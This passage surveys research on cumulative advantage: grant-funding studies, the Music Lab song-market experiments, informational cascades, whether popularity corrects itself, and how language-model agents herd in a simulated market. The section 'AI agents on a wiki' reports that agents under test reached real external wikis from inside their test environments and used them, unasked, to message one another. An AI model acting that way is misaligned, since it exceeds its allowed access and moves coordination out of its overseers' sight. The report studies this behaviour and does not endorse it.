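Grants are a more direct test of whether success leads to more success, because each one is large and scientists compete for them repeatedly. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. The programme ranks applicants by score and funds everyone above a cutoff. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in a competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

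| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Four years after the first competition, applicants just above the funding line had received about €40,000 more in later grants than those just below it. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and those above the line had received more than twice as much, not counting the first grant. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such differences, so a steady rise in ability with rank is unlikely to explain the gap.

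Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. The figures imply that 44% of the narrow winners who applied for a mid-career grant won one, compared with 25% of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing about 30% of the gap. If the winners had instead applied as rarely as the losers, about 18% of them would have won, closing about half of it. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the gap, assuming that the extra applicants would have been as strong as the actual ones.

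The rest of the gap does not seem to come from better published work, because the first grant did not visibly increase winners' publications or citations. Committees may have valued the earlier award itself, or the grant may have given winners time to write better proposals. Bol and colleagues cannot separate these explanations.

Researchers have since repeated the comparison with data from six funders in Canada and Europe, covering nearly 110,000 applications. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won a later grant. This difference is much smaller than the Dutch one, and there is about a 9% probability that an early win actually lowers the chance of a later grant.

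The same researchers also modelled the whole population of applicants, allowing for differences in quality. They estimated that an applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years of a success, compared with 29% after a rejection. Earlier funding did not raise later review scores. These results support the explanation that losers stop applying, but not that reviewers favour previous winners. They may overstate how often losers stop applying, because the data do not include applications to other funders.

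People who give up are easy to miss in a list of successes. In the grant data that Zhukov and colleagues analysed, everyone had a total of at least two, so someone who stopped applying after an early rejection does not appear.

### Does early failure make scientists better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, report a result that seems to contradict the Matthew effect. They studied junior scientists who applied for a major US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Before the funding decisions, applicants who narrowly missed a grant were statistically indistinguishable from those who narrowly won one on every characteristic measured.

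Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss caused 12.6% of narrow losers to leave the NIH system for good within ten years. But the narrow losers who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits (in the top 5% by citations for their field and year), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The narrow losers who stayed did this with $270,000 less NIH funding per person over those five years, although the gap disappeared in the next five. The gap in the Dutch study kept widening, but that comparison included people who had stopped applying, while the NIH comparison left out those who had dropped out of the system.

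Early failure may have strengthened the scientists who stayed, for example by teaching them something or making them work harder. It may also have screened out those who would have written fewer hits. To test for screening, Wang and colleagues removed winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. They removed winners with few hits and many papers, to raise the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible, but the narrow losers still had a higher hit rate.

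A rough calculation gives the same answer. If another 12% of the winners had left, and those 12% had published an average number of papers but no hits, the remaining winners' hit rate would have been about 15.1% instead of 13.3%, still below 16.1%.

This reasoning assumes that, apart from the extra 12%, the people who left were similar in both groups. Screening can have a much larger effect if winners and losers leave for different reasons. Suppose each group has 100 people, half with a hit rate of 20% and half with a rate of 6%, and rejection doesn't change anyone's work. If 40 winners leave at random, the remaining 60 have an average hit rate of 13%. If 52 losers leave, including all 50 with the lower rate, the remaining 48 have a hit rate of 20%. Removing another 12 winners, all with the lower rate, raises the winners' average only to about 15%, and the remaining gap is entirely due to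 differences in who left.

Data from the six funders point towards this kind of screening. Among people near the funding line who applied again five years later, early losers had higher citation impact than early winners between the two applications. But among everyone near the line, including those who never applied again, winners and losers had similar impact after the first decision. The researchers suggest that rejected applicants are especially likely to try again if their papers are well cited. For applications ten years apart, the losers' advantage disappeared at every funder.

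Screening therefore seems the better explanation for the advantage in general, though failure may have strengthened some NIH applicants. The result is also compatible with the Matthew effect, because rejection can reduce a group's total funding by driving people out while raising the average quality of those who remain.

### Luck among near-equals

The funding studies show that a small accident can grow into a large difference in later success. Because they compare people who are nearly equal, they provide little evidence about how often weaker scientists overtake much stronger ones.

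A scientist wins only a few large grants, so the first can strongly affect later ones, like an early draw from an urn with few balls. A slightly better applicant may well lose the first grant, and an applicant who then stops applying cannot catch up in later rounds.

Differences among applicants still matter across the whole field. In the Dutch programme, the €180,000 gap at the funding line was 40% of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. The other 60% must have other sources, such as ability or advantages from before the first competition. Across the six funders, early winners were 11 percentage points more likely than early losers to receive later funding, but the difference near the funding line was two or three points.

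These comparisons assume that a first grant has a similar effect on everyone, which may be wrong. A strong applicant who narrowly loses may have other sources of money, while a weak applicant who wins may not be able to use the grant well. A funder could find out whether early funding can make a weaker scientist more successful than a stronger one only by awarding some first grants by lottery among applicants of clearly different quality. A lottery limited to applicants near the funding cutoff would be fairer to near-equals, but it would not test this.

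## The Music Lab experiment and its successors

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran a contest several times among the same unknown songs, good and bad. The participants were 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. A real grant competition happens only once, so researchers who study it can compare only applicants who were nearly equal.

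### The same songs in eight worlds

The songs came from a website where bands posted their own music. Salganik and colleagues sampled about 200 bands, dropped those that were already fairly popular and wrote to most of the others. They used 48 of the 51 that agreed to take part. A student radio DJ and the music editor of the teenagers' website recognised none of them.

Each participant saw a menu of the 48 songs. Anyone who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it. People could listen to as many songs as they liked, but on average they tried fewer than four.

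The site randomly assigned a fifth of participants to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. The rest each joined one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started at zero downloads in each world, and each world had about 700 participants, so the experiment ran the same contest eight times.

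Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice, with about half the participants each time. In the grid experiment, each person saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. In the list experiment, the songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top in the eight worlds and in random order in the independent condition.

Sorting the songs strongly affected what people listened to. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that participants in the grid experiment had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance for a song of average popularity. In the list experiment, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

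Some of this difference probably comes from position alone. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that people in the independent condition also favoured the top of the list, even though its order was random. The list experiment therefore combines the effects of download counts and good position, as many real charts do.

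Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent condition. The 2009 paper calls this "appeal", which is more accurate because the share measures what this audience liked without knowing what others had chosen. It is also close to fitness in the models, which is the chance of the next gain when holdings have no effect. The measure contains some error because it is based on only about 33 downloads per song in the grid experiment.

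### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Let mᵢ be song i's share of all downloads in a world with S songs. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j)/(2S).

It is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song has every download.

Unpredictability compares the same song across worlds. If song i has share mᵢⱼ in world j, its unpredictability is

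uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k,

and the unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of uᵢ over all songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another contributes a difference of four percentage points for that pair.

Songs' shares of downloads would differ somewhat between worlds even if participants did not influence each other. Each world in the grid experiment had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. An average song had a 2.1% share, and chance alone would typically make that share differ by about half a percentage point between two worlds. Salganik and colleagues therefore gave the independent condition twice as many participants as a world, randomly split them in half 1,000 times, and used the average difference between the halves as a baseline.

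| | Grid experiment | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability compared with the baseline | Higher (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) |
| Correlation between a song's appeal and its share in a world | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Visible download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. Success was more unequal in every world of the list experiment than in any world of the grid experiment. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the list experiment, but Salganik and Watts report a p-value of about 0.06 for this difference. The evidence that social influence makes success less predictable is therefore stronger than the evidence that increasing the influence makes success even less predictable.

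### How much appeal decided

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. As a rough measure, appeal accounts for about 55% of the variation in shares in the grid experiment and 31% in the list experiment, in a straight-line fit. These percentages are the squares of the correlations in the last row of the table, which Hashemi and colleagues calculated from the original data.

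Some of the remainder is the ordinary chance variation that the baseline measures, and some is error in the measure of appeal, so not all of it is luck that feedback amplified. The relation between appeal and success is also curved, because small differences in appeal among the best songs went with larger differences in success.

A song's appeal predicts its average result across worlds much better than its result in any single world. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds in each experiment, and the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A record company sees only one world, so it cannot do this averaging.

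The best songs varied most between worlds in their share of downloads, while middling songs varied most in rank. If luck raised or lowered every song's share by a third, a song with 6% of downloads would gain or lose two percentage points, and a song with 1.5% would gain or lose half a point. Few songs have a share near 6%, so the top song might lose two points and fall only to third place. Many songs have shares between 1% and 2%, so half a point may move a middling song past a dozen others. The worst songs can hardly fall further, and to climb far they would have to multiply their share several times.

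Salganik and Watts also tested how well a song's appeal predicts its success in a single world. They added up the errors in the predicted shares of all 48 songs. In the list experiment, the total error was 0.77 for a forecast that gave every song an equal share and 0.65, or 16% lower, for one that used the shares from the independent condition. This reduction probably understates the value of knowing a song's appeal, because success was far more unequal in the worlds than in the independent condition. A forecaster who widened the gaps between the shares to allow for this should do better.

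### A different audience

Salganik and Watts repeated the list experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an earlier, unrelated study. This version had two worlds and one independent condition. The new participants were older, more international and more often male. They gave the songs 2.6 stars on average, instead of 3.3, and listened to about twice as many.

Visible counts again increased both inequality and unpredictability. Inequality in the two worlds was similar to that in the original list experiment, but different songs won. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight original worlds but came fifth and sixth in the new ones.

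Success in one market was almost useless for predicting success in the other. Using songs' shares in a world with one audience to predict their shares in a world with the other audience reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the reverse direction. For the new audience, using a song's appeal to that same audience reduced the error by 38%. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons purely suggestive. A song could also fail to repeat its success because the first result was lucky or because the second audience had different tastes, and the comparisons don't separate the two explanations.

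Success seemed somewhat more predictable with the new audience. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because people listened to more songs, so good ones were less likely to go unheard. If so, the strength of cumulative advantage depends partly on how much of the market each person samples. Participants could hear a fair part of a 48-song market, which nobody can do with all the music on sale. They also had no advertising or critics to guide them and could take part only once, so Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets. Salganik and Watts also point out that all 48 songs were available from the start, whereas real markets keep gaining new products.

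### Handing out early success at random

In Music Lab, early luck arose by itself. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) created it on four real websites. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, they gave randomly chosen people an early success and compared them with similar people who received nothing. The table combines figures from Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014) with figures for Wikipedia and Change.org from the State University of New York (SUNY).

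| Website | What some received at random | Later success | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation to a new project | At least one more donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | A "very helpful" rating for a new review | Further positive ratings after 14 days | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | An award for a very productive editor | At least one more award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | Twelve signatures on a new petition | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

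In all four experiments, those who received the early success did better, and the gap lasted to the end of the observation period. The petition result is the least certain, and the larger petition experiment by van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues found only a small effect. In a similar experiment on comment votes, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that a single arbitrary positive vote made later voters more likely to vote positively.

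The benefit of a boost did not grow in proportion to its size. On Kickstarter, van de Rijt and colleagues gave one group of projects nothing, a second group 1% of their goal from one donor, and a third group 4% from four donors. Other people then gave money to 32% of the projects in the first group, 74% in the second and 87% in the third. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant.

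These percentages give a rough estimate of the feedback exponent, γ. If donations to each project arrive independently at a steady rate, projects that started with four donors received donations about 1.5 times as fast as those that started with one, which implies a γ of about 0.3. The true value may be higher, because the calculation ignores differences in appeal between projects, and some weak projects would attract nobody however many donors they started with. Even so, the result suggests that feedback at this stage is well below proportional.

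Van de Rijt and colleagues likewise conclude that cumulative advantage may not produce extreme inequality without differences in quality or other advantages. They also warn that companies could sell early donations or reviews to people who want a boost. Such a service would work best for people with no support, since the first donor made by far the largest difference.

### AI agents on a wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions found they could edit several small German wikis from inside their test environments. The agents used the wikis to leave questions and answers for one another, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 5,929 of these edits, made under 1,201 usernames, in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*.

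An agent looking for a page could consult a list of the wiki's latest edits. Agents chose a page with a probability close to its share of the last 100 edits. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, a page with ten of the last 100 edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent edits, having a few past authors about doubled the chance of being chosen, but having fifty made no further difference.

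In this form of cumulative advantage, an edit helps a page attract more edits only until 100 newer edits have pushed it off the list. The number of visible edits is fixed, so one page can gain visibility only if others lose it, much as in the Moran process. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise chose a page by picking at random from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wikis.

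This match could have arisen without the agents copying one another's choice of page, because OpenAI's system gave the same task to many agents at about the same time. If a fifth of the active agents had a certain task, about a fifth of recent edits would be on pages for that task, and about a fifth of new agents would need those pages. Agents would then choose pages in proportion to recent edits even if they all ignored what the others were doing.

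The agents' wording is better evidence of copying, because the task did not determine it. For example, they used both "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. Agents that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" just 5% of the time. Across 17 such choices, when the majority wording on the page differed from the recent majority wording elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their study cannot show whether AI agents copy more than people do.

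### Language models in the song market

Hashemi and colleagues compared language models with people by running a version of Music Lab on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent received a description of a person, including age, country and taste in music, then picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For every model, they ran one independent condition, eight worlds that showed recommendation counts with the songs in random order, and eight that sorted the songs by count.

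Their main measure of herding is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the sum over all songs of p × log(p/q), where p is a song's share in a world and q is its share in the independent condition. It is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when songs were shown with counts in random order, and about four times when the songs were sorted. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with sorted songs.

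The results for unpredictability were more mixed. When songs appeared with counts in random order, all 13 models were less predictable than people. When songs were sorted, three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were slightly more predictable than people (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The eight models without this step were much less predictable. A song's share differed between two of their worlds by an average of 2.9 percentage points, more than twice the human figure.

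The next table shows how closely a song's share in a world followed its appeal to the same population.

| Population | Correlation, random order | Correlation, sorted by count |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Average of the eight models without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.34 |
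| Gemma 3 4B, the least capable model tested | 0.31 | 0.12 |

With sorted songs, success followed appeal more closely in six of the models (the first four in the table, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5) than among people. A model can beat people on this measure and still have higher divergence, because divergence also rises when the most appealing songs win by too much. The weaker models therefore herd more than people on every measure, while the three most capable exaggerate differences in popularity but mostly favour the more appealing songs. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index had lower divergence, especially with sorted songs.

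Early choices predicted later ones very well in the model populations. For Gemma 3 4B with sorted songs, the correlation between shares among the first 30 agents and shares among all later agents was 0.998. For people, it was 0.32 in the grid experiment and 0.72 in the list experiment. These figures are not fully comparable, because 30 people made only about 35 to 42 downloads, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations, which gives a steadier early ranking. Early choices may also match later ones simply because both reflect the songs' appeal.

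One of the comparisons with people seems to contain an error. Hashemi and colleagues report that visible counts raised the human Gini coefficient by 0.153 in the grid experiment, more than the average rise of 0.13 for reasoning models. But Salganik and Watts give an average of 0.34 in the grid worlds and 0.24 in the matching independent condition, a rise of 0.10. The 0.153 figure fits if the researchers instead subtracted the value for the list experiment's independent condition. With the correct baseline, inequality rose more for reasoning models than for people.

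The task also differed from the human one. People heard the songs and chose how many to try, while each agent read the lyrics of exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12, average divergence with sorted songs fell by 37%, which is consistent with the suspicion that sampling more songs weakens herding. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so the results may not apply to a mixture of models.

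The models also differed from people in how popularity changed during the experiment. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads followed appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. In the model populations with sorted songs, the average change in how closely downloads followed appeal was near zero, although Hashemi and colleagues note that a longer run might have brought popularity closer to appeal.

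## When popularity corrects itself

In the Music Lab worlds, every song started with no downloads, so early leads were small and accidental. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, created much larger false leads in a similar market with 12,207 participants. They let downloads build up for a while, then reversed the rankings of the 48 songs in two worlds. The most popular song swapped chart positions and download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. Later downloads added to these false counts.

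Most songs kept some of the advantage or disadvantage that the swap gave them, but the very best songs recovered. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data and looked at the two songs with the most extreme swap. Among the second half of participants, the former leader had 75 downloads to its rival's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other, although people had to scroll to the bottom of the page to find it. Popularity clearly led to more popularity, but perhaps not enough to keep a worse song ahead permanently.

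### When a false lead lasts

Van de Rijt calls an option inferior if fewer than half of people would choose it without knowing what others chose. An inferior option can stay in the lead only if the share of new choosers who pick it is at least as large as its share of choices so far. On the earlier graph, this means the response must lie on or above the diagonal.

Suppose 15% of people prefer A to B, but by chance 95% of the first choosers picked A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd's choices, 55% of it will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Most of this group still chooses the worse option, but A's lead shrinks. If the second group is as large as the first, A's overall share is now 75%, so only 45% of the next choosers pick it. Its share keeps falling towards 15%.

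With this rule, A's share ends at 15% unless people ignore their own taste completely, but how fast it gets there depends heavily on how much weight they give to the crowd. If that weight is w and n is the total number of choices, the gap between A's share and 15% shrinks on average as n^(−(1−w)). At a weight of 50%, A loses its majority once the total is about five times the number of choices in the false start, and at 90%, once it is about 3,900 times that number.

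### How people responded to false majorities

Van de Rijt applied his condition to six earlier experiments, including the inverted chart. The table covers the other five. In the petition, donation and rating experiments, and for the identical wines, neither option was better, so these rows test only whether a false lead lasts.

| Experiment | Support shown for the favoured option | Share of later choices it received |
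|---|---|---|
| Judging lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Judging lines, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing an urn, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing an urn, small wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Signing petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Kickstarter, four donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Product reviews, four good ratings against one | 80% | 48% |
| Two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
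| Wine with vinegar added, against one without | 88% | 17% |

The first two rows come from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Subjects had to say which of three lines matched another, after five to eight of Asch's assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Of the subjects, 37% went along, but this fell to 9% when one other person answered correctly. The 37% is far below 100% and towards the high end of the results in a review of 133 conformity studies, though researchers often cite it as proof of how strongly people conform.

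Rows with larger drops rule out a wider range of lasting shares. Suppose greater popularity never makes people less likely to choose an option. If 37% of people choose it when support for it is unanimous, its share cannot stay above 37%. The urn figures rule out much less, leaving open whether a wrong majority could last at, say, 70% or 95%.

In the inverted chart, the swap put the weaker song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. Its lead shrank in all 20, but the experiment ended before the correction was complete.

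Van de Rijt also measured how far correction had gone in the original 2006 worlds. In the grid experiment, the average rank correlation between a song's downloads and its appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.78 in the second. It was 0.79 in samples of the same size from the independent condition, so correction was almost complete. In the list experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, well short of the 0.75 in the matching samples.

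These are rank correlations, and van de Rijt's claim is about ranks. He accepts that social influence exaggerates differences in popularity and makes a song's share vary between worlds. He disputes only that social influence can keep a worse song ahead of a better one in the long run.

To follow the process for longer, he recruited 5,068 people online and gave them seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two film stars running for president. Among people who saw no popularity counts, 31% to 41% chose the weaker option. About 3,460 others saw counts that started with roughly 93% support for it. The first hundred chose it about half the time, but over the whole experiment only 34% to 43% did. The better option took the lead in all seven cases.

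This is the best evidence that a large false lead can disappear completely, but it is also a fairly easy case for correction. Participants saw both options side by side and received a dollar whatever they chose, so they had little reason to rely on the crowd. The counts moved the overall result by less than five percentage points on every question.

### Why rational people might copy a mistake forever

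A well-known economic theory predicts that false majorities will often last. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one at a time whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which is right with probability p, and sees all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

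The first person follows their own signal. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. When the first two make the same choice, the third person should copy them even if their own signal disagrees, because the two choices together are stronger evidence than one signal. The third choice therefore adds no new information, so everyone after that is in the same position, which is called an informational cascade. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person follows their own signal, as the first person did.

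A wrong cascade starts after two people if both signals are wrong, or if only the first is wrong and the coin favours copying. The probability is

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2.

With probability p(1 − p), no cascade has started and the process begins again. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

(1 − p)(2 − p)/[2(1 − p + p²)].

At p = 0.55, the chance of a wrong cascade is 43.4%. A crowd of any size does hardly better than one person acting alone, who is wrong 45% of the time. If 1,000 people could pool their signals instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The chance of a wrong cascade falls slightly, to 40.1%, if people with balanced evidence follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin.

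### Why real people break cascades

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues tested this theory in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* with the urn-guessing experiments in the table. Groups of 20 or 40 people guessed in turn which of two urns the computer was using. Each person privately saw one ball from the urn and knew all the earlier guesses. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. In theory, nearly every sequence of guesses should have settled into a single unbroken cascade, but only 25 of 322 did.

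Breaking a cascade can cost little. Suppose one urn holds five blue balls and four red, another holds five red and four blue, and two people have each seen a blue ball and guessed the mostly blue urn. If the next person sees a red ball, they have two pieces of evidence for the blue urn and one for the red. The blue urn is still more likely, but only by 5/9 to 4/9, so guessing red costs an average of 10 cents. If they see a blue ball instead, guessing red costs an average of 29 cents. In the experiments, 84% of those who broke a cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it.

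A break therefore gives later players new evidence, which in theory a cascade should never produce. Goeree and colleagues also found signs that people gave too little weight to earlier guesses compared with their own ball. This costs the individual money but helps the group, because it reveals information that a perfectly rational player's guess would not.

When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in over 21% of cases, while fewer than 6% of broken right cascades were followed by a wrong one. Errors therefore tended to correct themselves, but slowly, because most broken wrong cascades formed again around the same wrong urn.

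Cascades lasted much longer when each ball was stronger evidence. In one extra session where signals were right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 cascades never broke. At that accuracy, going against a new cascade costs a player with a contrary ball about 45 cents instead of 10. Wrong cascades should also be rarer, and would make up about 10% of cascades if people with balanced evidence follow their own signal.

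Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to be fragile. A cascade contains the information of only a few early choosers, even if millions have copied them since, so a little public evidence can overturn it. In their simulation with signals that are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade in 81% of runs. Adding an average of one public signal along the way raises this to 86%, and adding ten raises it to 98%.

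They give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old kind. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse.

### Trying a song and keeping it

As with the corn, people can try something because it is popular and then reject it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, built this distinction into a model of Music Lab. A listener first picks a song to play, with probability proportional to

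visibility of its position × (α × attractiveness of its title + downloads so far).

The listener then downloads it with a fixed probability, the song's keep rate, which doesn't depend on its popularity. The constant α works like the balls an urn starts with, divided among the songs according to how attractive their titles are. The best-fitting α was 900 for the grid experiment and 200 for the list, and a typical world ended with about 1,000 downloads, so other people's choices outweighed the titles much sooner in the list.

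If popularity affects only what people try, better songs should become more popular as more people hear them. In a simulation of the list experiment, downloads per 100 plays rose from about 39 in a normal-length run to 51 after 100,000 plays. Yet unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, compared with a fall from 0.005 to 0.00005 without social influence. Listeners found better songs, but luck still had a large effect on how successful each song was.

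The order of the list can explain why correction stalls. Once download counts are large, a song's growth rate in this model depends on its visibility times its keep rate. If people look at the top position 20% more often than the second, a song in second place with a 5% better keep rate falls further behind. Van de Rijt argues that neighbouring positions get nearly equal attention, which lets better songs climb one place at a time. That works only if the higher position's advantage in visibility is smaller than the better song's advantage in quality.

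### Changing the display order

A website can weaken this feedback by sorting its list differently. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, showed ten science stories to 1,621 people. Each person chose one story to read and could then recommend it. The researchers estimated a story's quality as the share of its readers who recommended it. They ran four worlds under each of four designs.

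| Order of stories | Recommendations visible? | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

A different story won in each of the four worlds when stories were ordered by popularity. When they were ordered by estimated quality and recommendations were visible, there were only two different winners, which were of similar quality. Unpredictability was significantly lower (p < 0.01), but success remained very unequal.

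Part of this improvement comes from the experiment's design. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, so every quality-ordered world had the same order at any given moment. Even an arbitrary shared order would have made the worlds more alike. A real website has only one world, and few readers from which to judge an unpopular story. Still, ordering by quality has a clear advantage in principle, because a story that many people open but few recommend moves down the list.

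The experiment also supports the model's treatment of trying and keeping as separate steps. Among people who had opened a story, neither its position nor the design detectably affected how likely they were to recommend it. But with about 100 people in each world, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

### What correction needs

Popularity can correct itself only if people can still find the unpopular option. Van de Rijt removed that possibility in another version of his experiment. Participants saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same option, the computer recorded it as the participant's own choice. The weaker option locked in on two of the seven questions.

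Limited access made correction extremely slow, even where most people with a real choice preferred the better option. If 42% of the people with a real choice pick the weaker option and it starts with 93% support, the total number of choices must grow about ten million-fold before the two options are equally popular, because hardly anyone sees the better one. Access is similarly limited when shops have little shelf space, when journalists mostly cover people who are already famous, or when scientists find papers through textbooks and citations.

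Self-correction also requires that an option's value not depend on its popularity. This condition fails for Arthur's competing technologies, which improve as more people adopt them. It fails in a bank run too, because a depositor who believes the bank is sound may still lose money by leaving it there while everyone else withdraws. Penalties for dissent similarly make the unpopular option worse for anyone who chooses it. In these cases, more choosers can extend the lead of the wrong option.

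Finally, popularity corrects itself only if enough people choose after the false start. An election ends on a fixed day, whether or not voters have had time to correct an early bandwagon. An investor who bets against an overpriced share may run out of money before the price falls. A seller who buys false ratings may sell all the goods before later ratings correct the false ones. Van de Rijt warns that people who can manipulate popularity counts may profit even if the distortion is temporary.

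## How much ability a dominant position reveals

Suppose one of two competitors is 5% fitter than the other, but we don't know which. Each starts with one unit, feedback is proportional, and the less fit side's holdings grow ten-thousandfold on average. As we saw earlier, the fitter side leads in 61% of such contests. If each side was equally likely to be the fitter one beforehand, the side we find in the lead has a 61% chance of being the fitter one. The table repeats the calculation for larger fitness advantages.

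| Edge of the fitter side | Chance that the leader is the fitter side |
|---|---|
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 99.99% |

Knowing the leader's share as well doesn't help much. With an edge of 5%, a leader that holds 90% of the units has a 68% probability of being the fitter side, and this probability never exceeds 72%, even as the share approaches 100%. An extreme share usually means that the trailing side had a terrible start, which can happen to either side.

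In practice, we rarely know the size of the edge. Suppose five possible sizes were equally likely before the contest, and we then learn which side leads.

| Leader's fitness relative to its rival | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 20% | 0.004% |
| 5% less fit | 20% | 15% |
| Equal | 20% | 20% |
| 5% fitter | 20% | 25% |
| Twice | 20% | 40% |

The lead is weak evidence that the leader is slightly better than its rivals rather than slightly worse, but it practically rules out the leader being only half as fit as they are.

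Stronger feedback makes dominance more complete but a weaker sign of ability. When the feedback strength γ is above 1, one side ends with everything, but if both sides start with small, equal stocks, the winner is often the less fit side. When γ is below 1, the fitter side is sure to lead in the long run, though it may hold little more than half if it is only slightly fitter. A lead is better evidence of ability when the starting stocks are larger, because early luck then matters less.

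Growth relative to size can reveal more about ability than the lead itself. Suppose the trailing side holds 30% of 26,000 units. It should win about 3,100 of the next 10,000 if it is 5% fitter than the leader, and about 2,900 if the leader is 5% fitter. That difference is about four times the typical chance variation. But the method requires a very accurate value for γ, the exponent on size. If γ is 0.94 instead of 1, a trailing side that is only as fit as the leader should also win about 3,100.

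### The winner among many

The more entrants a contest has, the less likely the winner is to be the most able. The economist Robert Frank showed this with a simulation in a 2016 book on luck. According to Financial Advisor's *Why luck plays a big role in making you rich*, each participant had a skill score that counted for 98% of the result and a random luck score that counted for 2%. The most skilled person won 22% of the time with 1,000 participants and 6% of the time with 100,000.

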